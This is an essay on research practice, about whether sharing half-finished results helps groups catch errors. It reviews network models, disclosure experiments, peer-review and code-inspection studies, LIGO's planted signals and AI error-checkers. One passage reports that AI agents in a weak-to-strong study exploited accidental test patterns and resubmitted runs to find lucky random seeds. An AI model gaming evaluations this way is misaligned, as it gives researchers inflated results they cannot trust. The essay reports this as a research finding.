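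Zollman now accepts that the value of diversity depends on the difficulty of the problem. In his 2025 survey he maintains that variety in what people try helps with hard problems. He lists several ways to preserve it, including sparse networks, strong initial opinions and even confirmation bias, though many of them slow the group down. Wu and O'Connor, in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2023), also warn that preserving variety can delay agreement on a successful theory. Willis still defends sharing less, arguing in *A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation* (2026) that a community can benefit under specific conditions if some members cut themselves off.

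Other models make it harder to give general advice about how connected a group should be. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changes several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions and finds that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) simulates groups of AI agents and reports some of the largest gains in accuracy for fully connected groups, although their members' views became less diverse.

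### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

Ines can post her logs, her plot, or a message that the method works, and these give her colleagues very different information. Assaad argues in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025) that models of communication reach conflicting conclusions partly because their definitions of communication differ. He simulated groups of ten people who spent 100 rounds deciding whether a hypothesis was true. In every round, each member ran a test that gave the right answer with a fixed probability between 0.51 and 0.9. Assaad then computed what the same people would believe if they shared their test results, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours' beliefs, exchanged yes-or-no verdicts, or said nothing.

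When everyone interpreted the tests correctly, passing on results worked best, followed by averaging. Exchanging verdicts generally did worse than not communicating at all, and groups often agreed unanimously on the wrong answer. Members treated each verdict as a new test result, even when a neighbour was repeating an earlier opinion or one taken from someone else. A few early mistakes could therefore look like a lot of evidence.

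This may explain some of the pessimism about frequent communication. Angere and Olsson (2017) base the advice in their title, *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, on a model in which scientists exchange verdicts. The advice applies better to a chat channel where people post messages such as "looks good" than to one where they post logs. Assaad's simulation doesn't refute Zollman, though, because its group members test the hypothesis every round whatever they believe, so they can't give up too soon.

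Hearing which explanation a colleague favours can still help if she has seen something the others haven't. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models a dispute between two theories of burning. The phlogiston theory implies that a burning substance loses mass, and the oxygen theory implies that it gains mass. In one simulation the mass went up, but only eight of the sixteen agents measured it. The other eight measured gas uptake, for which the two theories initially made the same prediction. All the agents began by giving the two theories equal probability. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the agents measuring gas uptake came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

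People who look only at Ines's accuracy plot are in the same position as the gas group. They can't tell a good method from a leaked test set, because both can produce a high score. Someone who has compared the training problems with the test problems can tell the difference, and she should tell the others which explanation she believes. The message in this model also includes the strength of the sender's support, which Assaad's verdicts do not. In practice, the person who compared the problems could also share the list of 140 matches.

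### Bugs, scrutiny and distrust

None of these models includes a bug like the broken filter. Zollman's scientists can get unlucky results, but those results always come from the method they believe they are testing, so more trials eventually correct them. If several laboratories use the same leaked benchmark, more trials only make them more confident in the wrong number. If each laboratory's estimate contains the same error b and independent noise with standard deviation σ, the typical error in the average of N estimates is √(b² + σ²/N). With a shared error of 5 points and noise of 4, one laboratory is typically off by 6.4 points and the average of 16 laboratories by 5.1, and adding more laboratories can't bring the typical error below 5. To remove the shared error, someone has to use a different benchmark or inspect this one.

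The scientists in Zollman's and Assaad's models also never question a result. They adjust their beliefs when they learn a colleague's number or opinion, without asking, for example, which saved copy of an AI model produced the score. Some models of argument come closer to including such challenges. In work by Borg and colleagues that Zollman describes in his survey, the benefit of communication depends partly on whether scientists will share arguments against their own current position. This suggests that a presenter who hides her failed runs may remove much of the value of a meeting, however many people attend.

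Sharing has drawbacks that a detection calculation leaves out. Zollman also describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which only people who have already accepted a false idea take up the correction and pass it on, so the correction spreads less widely than the idea did. A wrong result that is easy to withdraw within a group of four may be hard to withdraw from a public post. Reading other people's results also takes time. In the model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers in large communities have to stop more often to catch up with a fast-moving research front, which slows overall progress.

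Readers may also give preliminary work less weight. In Zollman's example with four researchers, if D had counted C's result at half strength, her probability would have fallen only to 0.51, and she would have tried the new treatment again. But the same caution makes people slow to accept correct results. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) finds that discounting good evidence delays a correct consensus even when everyone is otherwise rational.

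Readers do more harm when they discount results according to who reports them. *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”* reimplements a model by Weatherall and O'Connor in which people disbelieve evidence from colleagues whose views differ enough from their own. The group splits into factions even though everyone reports honestly. A reader who discounts every result based on a single run, whoever posts it, would avoid this particular problem.

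## Experiments that vary when results are shared

In Zollman's model, a group that shares every result can abandon a good method too early. Several teams have tested related questions by varying when people or AI agents could see each other's work. Under intermediate disclosure, people share work while it is still in progress, much as laboratories in the Human Genome Project released sequence data within 24 hours of discovery. Under final disclosure, they share work only when it is complete, as with a patent or a journal article.

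### A programming contest under two rules

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, compared the two rules in a two-week contest. They recruited 733 people from TopCoder, a programming competition platform. A little under half were professionals and the rest were students. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program that identifies the gene segments a genetic sequence came from. The platform ran each submission on 100,000 sequences and automatically scored its accuracy and speed.

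Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill, took them three at a time and randomly assigned one to each of three groups of about 244. In the final-disclosure group, people could see everyone's scores but not their code, and they were not allowed to talk to each other. In the intermediate-disclosure group, every submission was listed immediately, and anyone could read its code. A mixed group followed the final-disclosure rules for the first week and the intermediate-disclosure rules for the second.

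Each group was awarded $1,000 in prizes at the end of each week. In the closed group, the five best programs won $500, $250, $125, $75 and $50. In the open group, the five best won half those amounts, and the other $500 went to people whose earlier programs the winners had used. Participants listed the programs they had drawn on and estimated how much of their own solution came from each.

| | Final disclosure | Mixed | Intermediate disclosure |
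|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

People put in less effort under the open rule. Fewer took part, and participants reported working 10.0 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the closed group, although only 60% answered that question. Participants in the closed group submitted an average of 6.9 programs each. The paper reports 3.9 for the open group, but its totals of 99 programs and 33 people give 3.0, so the 3.9 seems to be a small error.

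The open group still produced by far the best program. Of its 33 submitters, 30 read other people's code, opening an average of 34 programs each. But the gain was concentrated among the top scores. The open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's, and the mixed group had the highest median of the three.

Three experts classified every program by which of ten techniques it used. The closed group tried 27 combinations of techniques, while the open group tried 19 and its submissions were more concentrated on a few of them. Individual scores rose and fell independently in the closed group, but most scores in the open group rose together. People who can read a good solution waste less time on poor ones, but fewer of them find out whether a neglected approach would have been better.

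Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that some of the loss of variety must come from the drop in effort. The open group tried a new approach about once in every five programs, compared with once in twelve for the closed group. Later programs are less likely to contain something new, so these rates don't show that openness encouraged variety, but they make it hard to say how much variety the open group would have lost if it had worked as hard as the closed group.

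The contest had 733 participants but only one group under each rule. In the open group, a single good program early in the first week could improve the scores of everyone who read it, so the whole comparison might have looked different if its author had been ill. Boudreau and Lakhani added the mixed group partly to check for this. The mixed group fell between the other two on most measures. That is reassuring, but it can't show how much two groups under the same rule would differ.

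People in the open group may also have worked less because their top prize was $250 instead of $500. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent research, makes this objection and adds that openness gives weaker programmers a reason to enter, since they can copy a strong program near the end. The fall in effort probably applies more to competing laboratories than to Ines's group, whose members will share credit for the same paper.

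Automatic scoring may matter most. Someone in the open group who found a program with a score of 90 knew that it worked and was worth copying, but Ines's colleagues can't be sure of that when they see her 71%. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the better performance under intermediate disclosure "is not a generalizable finding". They expect the trade-off to appear elsewhere, but they expect the balance to depend on the problem.

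### Constant, intermittent and no contact

The mixed group's high median might be chance, but other experimenters have since tested whether a period of separate work helps. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, 2018) put people in groups of three and asked them to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds and earned 50 cents for every round in which they found the shortest route. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes in every round after the first. In others, they saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, or never.

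Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route in 48.3% of trials, compared with 44.1% for groups with no contact and 33.3% for groups with constant contact. After adjusting for the map and other factors, the advantage of intermittent over constant contact was statistically significant, but the advantage over no contact was not. Averaged over all attempts, routes were about equally good with intermittent and constant contact and worse with no contact. Groups with no contact tried an average of 30.5 different routes, compared with 27.5 for groups with intermittent contact and 21.4 for groups with constant contact.

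Intermittent contact helped even the person who already had the best route. Her route improved most when she saw the other two after a period of working alone, although both were worse than hers, because they then contained more of the correct stretches that hers lacked. With constant contact, the three routes had usually become too similar for the others to contain such stretches.

Bernstein and colleagues ran a second set of trials in which the software saved each person's best route and let them reload it with one click. Groups found the shortest route in 39.1% of these trials with constant contact, 39.3% with intermittent contact and 38.1% with none. People explored less when they could return to a saved solution. Researchers nearly always keep their old code and models, so their work seems closer to this second set than to the first. The first set is therefore probably a weaker argument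 than it appears for choosing a weekly meeting over a chat channel where every plot appears at once.

### Well-connected and sparse groups

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) found that faster sharing helped. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched together for the best solution to a problem. Well-connected groups did better than poorly connected ones, and groups that shared did better on average than people searching independently.

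Players had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape by choosing coordinates on a map. Each person made 15 choices and could see the choices and payoffs of three others. Everyone had three contacts in every network, but the average number of steps between two people ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of the human games and found that groups with shorter paths still earned more. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if path length made no difference, was 0.010 when each game was counted separately. It rose to 0.082 when the games on each of the eight networks were averaged, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of games.

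Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, got the opposite result with 180 data scientists. The task was closer to AI research, since participants had to choose which variables to include in a statistical model. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same data from the same starting points. Members of one group could see the best four models from the whole group, while members of the other could see only their four neighbours' models.

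After the first round, the average model was 69% better in the fully connected groups, because most people had copied the best one available. By the end, the sparse group was ahead in all eight trials, on both its best model and its average. Four of the eight sparse groups and none of the fully connected ones found the best possible model. People in both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but those in the sparse groups started from more varied models and found 36% more solutions.

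Several differences between the tasks could explain the conflict:

- **Payment.** Mason and Watts's participants earned points in every round, so a group that found a good point early gained even if another group caught up later. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) notes that Mason and Watts found no significant difference in the chance of reaching the best solution.
- **The search.** On a map, nearby points tend to have similar payoffs, so someone who copies a good point can usefully search around it. In Brackbill and Centola's task, the value of one variable depended on the others. Their software also returned people to their old model whenever a change made it worse, which made it easy to get stuck.
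- **The amount of contact.** If ten people sit in a ring and each sees four neighbours, two people are 1.7 steps apart on average. Brackbill and Centola's sparse groups of ten were therefore better connected than any of Mason and Watts's groups. Perhaps more contact helps up to some point and then starts to hurt, although the difference in group size makes this a guess.

Group performance also depends on how people use the results they see. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which well-connected groups did better when members copied the most common solution, and poorly connected groups did better when members copied the best one. A leaderboard encourages people to copy the best solution.

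Contact can also affect the search for facts and the search for explanations differently. In *Facts and Figuring* (2014), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer gave people a detective problem and varied how many of each person's contacts were also in contact with each other. Closely knit groups found more new facts per search and solved the problem best overall, but they proposed fewer different theories. In a research group, that would mean fewer repeated experiments but a greater risk that everyone settles on the same interpretation of a plot. That risk might matter a lot in interpretability, where several explanations often fit the same measurements.

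### Groups of AI agents

A team can run the same AI agents with and without sharing. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes four agents working to speed up programs for graphics processors. Agents that shared their experience produced faster programs than separate agents in five of seven comparable cases. Sharing improved results in all four cases with GPT-6-Astra but worsened them in two of the three with GPT-5.6-Luna. Agents that shared and also had different research roles did best in all seven. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports three runs of a pair of agents with shared knowledge and three without, on a task that involved training a language model. The pairs that shared knowledge improved faster and had a higher average best score.

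More sharing usually reduced variety among people, but it can increase variety among AI agents. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), agents looked for new biological findings, either separately or with access to each other's work. Almost half of the separate agents' findings overlapped substantially. The connected agents' top 25 contained no duplicates, and experts judged their findings more novel and higher in quality.

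This makes sense if the agents are copies of one model, since they are likely to have the same first idea. In an extreme case, He and colleagues gave Mason and Watts's game to groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the copies chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. Adding one sentence that told them to start at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3. Keeping such agents apart does little to make them independent. Human researchers differ more, but two people who trained in the same group may share more habits than they realise.

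Sharing doesn't guarantee variety among agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents posted their findings and code to a common forum. In one team, each agent started with a different research direction, and in the other the agents chose for themselves. The second team quickly concentrated on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. Both teams shared their results, so the experiment can't show whether sharing helped. It does suggest that giving people different starting points before they compare results is an easy precaution.

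### High scores and undetected errors

None of these experiments counted how many bugs people found or how many claims they withdrew. The route-planning task left almost no room for such errors, because the computer measured every route correctly. A bug in a TopCoder program would usually lower its score, which gave the programmer a reason to look for it, but Ines's broken filter raised her score. Under the open contest's rules, other participants would have had good reason to copy her program, including the filter, and little reason to ask why it scored so well. Someone might have noticed the fault while reading the code, but the contest offered no prize for reporting it.

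The experiments with AI agents are closer to real research because an agent can get a high score for the wrong reason. Wen and colleagues found that their agents exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding tests and submitted results repeatedly to find lucky random seeds. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects its own adaptation of the method was at fault, so the original result may still be right.

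*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four Claude agents that spent 104 hours training a small language model and could read each other's results and notes throughout. The agents picked up each other's good ideas and trained models within hours, and they brought the model up to the level of its developer's own version. They noticed when their training data had the wrong format, length or difficulty, but they rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct, even though they read each other's work every day. The study had no comparison group without sharing, so it can't show whether agents working separately would have checked more.

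Even a simple experiment can contain a bug. Bernstein and colleagues used six maps but analysed only five, because a programming error meant that results from the sixth couldn't be compared with the others. They don't say who noticed the error or when, which is the information needed here.

An experimenter could test whether frequent sharing of half-finished results helps catch errors by slightly changing the TopCoder contest. She could divide the participants into many small groups, give every group starter code with a known fault that raises scores, and pay people for correct reports of errors as well as for good programs.

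## Experiments with planted errors: what reviewers, meetings and AI checkers find

Researchers have planted errors in medical and psychological papers, mainly to measure how well journal reviewers and AI systems find them. Software engineers have run related experiments on whether people find more faults in a meeting or on their own.

### Journal reviewers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over the study period. They had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper.

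On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, close to the 30% chance assumed earlier for each of Ines's five colleagues. On the second and third papers they found an average of 2.71 and 3.0. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, so these averages are fairly precise. Three such reviewers working independently would together find at most 64% of the major errors, and probably fewer, because some errors were hard for almost everyone.

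Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. But fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper reported it, compared with over 60% of those who rejected one. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study.

Training helped a little at first. According to ASAPbio's summary of the trial, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, an organisation that combines medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. These results give little support for using a one-off talk on common bugs to improve a research group's checking.

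The experiments count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, which may be fewer than they noticed. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, once put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of them later described telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if asked. That seems a reasonable way to treat a hopeless paper, but it would have counted as at least five misses. But stopping early can't explain most of the misses in the later trial, because the reviewers who rejected a paper found more errors than those who didn't.

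Missing information seems harder to notice than a visible mistake. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Readers also seem to rarely compare details carefully. According to an editorial described in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

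### Meetings and solitary readers

In a software inspection, several people read a program or design separately and then usually meet to discuss it. Most experiments on inspection use faults that people made by accident, so the total number of faults is less certain than with planted errors. But unlike the journal studies, these experiments test whether a group finds more faults by talking.

Lawrence Votta's 1993 study of design inspections at AT&T suggested that inspection meetings find few new faults. On average, only about 5% of the faults first came up at the meeting. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) found a much higher share, 30%, across 88 inspections of a compiler that Lucent Technologies was writing for its telephone switches. The reviewers, mostly drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers, worked in randomly assigned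 teams of one, two or four.

Those meetings also removed some false alarms. Only 13% of the issues reviewers noted beforehand were real defects. About half were false alarms, and most of the others concerned style or ease of maintenance. The meetings dropped about 26% of the issues, but many false alarms remained. Of the issues left on the meeting's list, 22% led to no change in the code.

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues examined why the two studies disagreed in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. Some developers said they prepared by looking for faults, while others said they read the code only to become familiar with it and left the search for the meeting. The second group would find more faults at the meeting as a result. In notes from some of the inspections, only 30% of the faults first found in meetings came up during or just after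 a visible discussion. Many of the others may have turned up simply because people were reading the code a second time.

A high share of errors found in meetings can mean that nobody checked the results carefully beforehand. In many research groups, colleagues first see a plot when it appears on a slide. Any errors they catch then count in the meeting's favor, even if they would have caught more by spending the same hour alone with the data.

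McCarthy and colleagues tested this possibility with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The teams inspected written requirements for a car's cruise control and a water-level monitor. The first document had 26 known faults and the second had 42. The teams used one of three methods, and each inspection had two sessions of up to two and a half hours.

| First session | Second session | Known faults found |
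|---|---|---|
| Each person reads alone to become familiar with the document | The team meets to look for faults | 19% |
| Each person looks for faults alone | The team meets to combine its findings and look for more | 23% |
| Each person looks for faults alone | Each person looks again, alone | 46% |

These averages come from only 13 inspections, and the students may not have prepared as professionals would. But Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that when the experiment later included 27 professional developers, inspections without meetings again found more faults. In the first session, people searching alone did about equally well whether or not a meeting followed. The difference arose in the second session, when reading alone again uncovered more new faults than a meeting did.

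An independent experiment, *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998), supports part of this. It compared the two approaches with 24 groups of three. The meetings took significantly more effort and didn't find significantly more defects, but they reduced false alarms, and the participants preferred them. *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (Porter and Johnson, 1997) re-analysed both experiments within one framework and found many similarities between the results. It seems safe to conclude that a meeting finds no more defects than the same people would find by reading again, although the twofold difference in the student experiment may be too large to expect elsewhere.

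*A Family of Empirical Studies*, a 2010 lecture on Porter's experiments, gives little support for holding meetings to catch faults that individuals rarely see. It reports that inspections with meetings found 5 of 42 faults more often than inspections without them, and only one of these differences was statistically significant. With 42 comparisons, chance could easily produce one. Inspections without meetings also generated the most false alarms, so someone has to spend time sorting through what the individual reviewers report.

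A group that sorts through objections can throw out correct ones. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the defects that members of 31 teams reported separately in a requirements document with those each team reported after meeting. The pooled individual reports did significantly better for defects of every severity, so the meetings must have lost more real defects than they added. At Lucent, teams of four dropped a larger share of issues than teams of two, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of those issues were real. This may help explain why four reviewers found no more defects than two, even though reviewers in the same team seldom found the same ones.

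Something similar could happen in a research meeting when a presenter has a quick answer to every objection. If someone asks Ines whether her training data contains test problems, she can honestly reply that she filtered them out, and the group will probably move on. If the group instead wrote the question down and asked her to show how many problems the filter removed, it would take a little longer, but they would learn that it removed none.

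Scheduling also matters when the aim is to find errors early. At Lucent, a typical meeting took place 10.5 working days after the author asked for an inspection. Porter and Votta describe a later system there, HyperCode, that eliminated the meeting. It showed each reviewer's findings to the others almost immediately, so the author could begin repairs while people were still reading. Early results suggested that it shortened inspections by about 25% with no apparent loss of effectiveness. HyperCode shared findings quickly, as a project's chat channel does, but its users had to read the code itself.

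### LIGO's planted signals

Reviewers and inspection teams examine one document at a time, whereas LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves, has tested the internal checks of an entire scientific collaboration. Its detectors measure tiny changes in the distances between mirrors, and a few people were allowed to secretly move the mirrors to imitate a passing wave. Everyone else knew that this might happen, but not when. They had to fully analyze each candidate signal and decide whether to announce it before learning whether it was fake.

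One of these blind injections appeared in the data in September 2007. After about 18 months of work, the collaboration considered the evidence too weak to claim a discovery, and then learned that the signal was fake. A stronger one appeared in September 2010. Automated searches flagged it within minutes, and the collaboration estimated that noise would produce a candidate this strong only about once in 7,000 years. Members spent six months checking the result and preparing a paper before learning in March 2011 that this signal was also fake.

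LIGO planted fake signals rather than errors, so the exercise measured how often the collaboration would dismiss something real. This is also the mistake that matters most in Zollman's model. The decision about the 2007 signal may have been reasonable given the noise, but it shows that strict checking can lead researchers to dismiss real findings. LIGO added the fake signals at the detectors, so they also tested every later step, including software that might have lost or distorted a signal.

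An AI research group could run a similar test with errors. One member could secretly copy 50 test problems into a colleague's training data and leave a dated note in a sealed envelope. The time until somebody noticed would directly measure how early the group's checks catch the error. A small experiment would be best, since the group would have to repeat it afterwards. The result might make the group's checks look better than they are, because people who know that an error may have been planted are likely to check more carefully than usual.

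### An AI checker on published papers

Bianchi and colleagues built their AI checker on OpenAI's GPT-5. One model looks for mistakes in a paper, and a second removes false alarms. The checker looks for errors that have a definite answer, such as an invalid step in a proof or a number in the text that contradicts a table. Its instructions exclude matters of judgement, including experimental design.

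The checker flagged at least one mistake in all but 19 of 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR, three major machine learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 54% of them were in mathematics. Most of the flagged mistakes were minor. For example, one robotics paper gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. The checker can detect the mismatch, but someone would need the code to know which number is right.

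One of the more serious mistakes was an invalid step in a paper on optimal control, which undermined three of the paper's four main theoretical results. Depending on the venue, between 24% and 36% of papers had at least one flagged mistake that might affect a reader's interpretation. These percentages are less reliable than the total count, because people often disagreed with the checker, and with each other, about which mistakes were that important.

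People examined 316 possible mistakes flagged by the AI checker and found that 83.2% were real. All 316 came from 60 papers in which the checker had flagged a potentially serious mistake, so the share may differ in other papers. Many of the false alarms arose because the software that converts PDFs to text made errors, such as dropping a square root sign.

On average, the checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted in their own papers. It did best on mathematics, at 66.7%, and worst on incorrect cross-references, at 53.8%. The average is about twice the share that Schroter's reviewers found, but the two results are only loosely comparable, because those reviewers were looking for flaws in the design of medical studies, while many of the mistakes planted in the AI papers were slips in formulas, tables and citations.

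If 83.2% of the 4.66 mistakes flagged per paper are real and the checker finds 60% of all real mistakes, the average paper contains roughly 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6, or 6.5, mistakes of this kind. This estimate assumes that the small samples represent papers in general and that planted mistakes are as easy to find as natural ones, which may not be true.

The average number of mistakes flagged per paper rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. At TMLR, it rose from 5.0 in 2022 and 2023 to 5.5 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain some of the rise, since they add text to check, but the number also rose when the team gave the checker only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. A hand-check of 60 papers across all the venues and years doesn't show whether false alarms also became more common. The rise is consistent with authors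 and reviewers having less time per paper, but doesn't establish that this is the cause.

A checker that costs less than 50 cents a paper is well worth running on a draft. Ines could use it in week 9 and probably remove several mistakes before submission. It would be much less useful in week 2, because most of the errors it finds are in mathematics, and a plot in a chat channel usually has none. It also reads the PDF but not the code, so it can't detect her broken filter any better than a journal reviewer can.

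### Errors that every system missed

Other AI systems look for weaknesses in methods as well as contradictions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several of them by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Litvak drew the errors from a list of 62 types, including statistical errors, unsupported causal claims and overgeneralised results. In his first attempt, AI models found the errors too easily, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting information such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

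The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so a current model might catch more.

Combining systems helped a lot. As with human readers, a second checker is most useful if it finds different errors. The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. One of those tools, Refine.ink, caught only 57 by itself but had more unique finds than any other system. Running the same model three times found nothing new.

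But the systems' misses were far from independent. If they had been, the eleven scores Litvak reports would imply that all the systems would miss the same error only about once in 6,500. They all missed seven out of 100. In each of these seven cases, Litvak had removed information from the paper. In one, he deleted the statements about preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan before the data come in) and the assurance that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. None of the systems flagged the possibility that the authors had tried several measures and reported the one that worked, which a careful reviewer would ask about.

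Litvak connects this with an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document. His systems received only the edited paper, so they had to identify what was missing based on what a psychology paper should contain.

In this experiment, an AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. He also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5's best run produced 512 comments, about 51 per paper, only a fraction of which can match planted errors. The others may point out real problems in the original papers or may be wrong, and someone would have to read them to find out. The systems that caught more planted errors generally made more comments, so part of their advantage may come from commenting more.

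Litvak also points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. If most real errors were simple contradictions, a detection rate of 71% would be too pessimistic, and if most were omissions, it would be too optimistic. He cites another group that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and found 71.6% of them with its best system. The agreement is encouraging, but that group also chose which errors to plant, so its result doesn't show how well the checkers would do on the mix of errors in real papers.

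### Missing controls and unshown code

Half-finished results probably omit more than papers do. Ines's plot leaves out the scores of the other nineteen saved copies, a result on problems the model can't have seen, and the number of training problems her filter removed. She also has no control run, such as training with random rewards, to check whether something other than her method could cause the gain.

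Readers can compare a psychology paper with what such papers usually contain, but there is no such standard for a plot shared partway through a project. Colleagues can't tell whether a missing control was overlooked or is planned for later, so they can easily give the author the benefit of the doubt. People and AI systems would probably find an even smaller share of the errors in such a plot than in a finished paper, though none of these experiments tested this.

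A large advantage of early sharing is that colleagues can ask for what is missing. A journal reviewer who wants another control may wait months for it, and a checker that receives only a PDF can't get it at all, but Ines can open her training data during the meeting. This can make up for the poorer material only if somebody asks the right question.

Porter and Votta describe an inspection experiment in which 48 students and 21 professional developers searched requirements documents for faults. Some worked without a set method, some used a checklist, and others followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, with each team member assigned a different class. The people with procedures found more of the faults they were looking for and no fewer of the other faults. Those with a checklist did no better than those without a method.

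For Ines's group, an item that reads "check for leakage" may therefore achieve very little. Specific jobs would probably work better, because nobody would have to guess from the plot what is wrong. One colleague could search the training data for twenty test problems, ignoring spacing and punctuation. A second could ask for the score of every saved copy of the model, and a third could propose the simplest other explanation for the gain and the run that would rule it out.

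AI checkers would also need different material. A checker that sees only Ines's plot and caption is about as likely to find the leak as her colleagues are. Given the code, the training data and the test set, it can compare the problems directly and report the 140 matches. The 60% and 71% detection rates come from systems that read papers, so they are a poor guide to how well a checker would do with code and data. A group could find out without much work by planting a few leaks in old projects and counting how many the checker reports, and how many it wrongly reports in projects without any.

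## Studies of working laboratories and surveys of scientists

Recordings of laboratory meetings show how people respond to unfinished results, and surveys record what scientists say about sharing and about their own mistakes. In an ordinary meeting, colleagues who ask about a plot are often trying to understand it or to suggest the next experiment, and any errors they catch are a by-product. Nobody knows how many errors the results contain, whereas in an experiment with planted errors, the experimenter knows the number and the checkers know that they are looking for faults.

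### Recordings of laboratory meetings

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories at a large American university. *How scientists think* (1997) describes how he followed 19 research projects there. Before a weekly meeting, he asked the presenter what the data meant and what should happen next. He recorded the meeting and interviewed the presenter again afterwards. Coders trained in molecular biology then divided the transcripts into single statements and classified the reasoning in them.

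Colleagues often changed the presenter's conclusions. In one talk, a postdoctoral researcher in an HIV laboratory presented five sets of findings and drew 11 general conclusions from them. Other members of the laboratory changed seven of these, narrowing three, broadening one, replacing two and discarding one. Dunbar gives counts only for this talk but reports that people challenged each other's conclusions in this way in all four laboratories.

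Of the examples in these recordings, the three narrowed conclusions come closest to catching an overclaim. Ines could also have used some of the remarks Dunbar quotes. One scientist doubted a result from PCR, a method for copying DNA, because copying DNA a billion times will probably produce something that looks right by chance: "A monkey will eventually type Shakespeare, given the opportunity." The same objection applies to choosing the best of twenty saved copies of a model.

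To study surprises, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker examined four meetings of an immunology laboratory. The presenters reported 70 results. They had made no prediction for 30 of these, and 18 of the other 40 were unexpected. The group spent far more time on the surprises. Dunbar counted 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected results and 23 about the 22 expected ones, or roughly ten per surprise and one per expected result. He chose this laboratory because it had plenty of both expected and unexpected results, so the 18 in 40 may not be typical.

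*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) later covered a larger set of Dunbar's recordings, from 12 meetings in three molecular biology laboratories, with 165 experiments and 417 results. More than half of the results, 223, went against the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of these, suggesting for example that the incubation temperature had been wrong, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results and got the same result again in 84 cases. They were then much readier to reconsider the theory, offering theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84.

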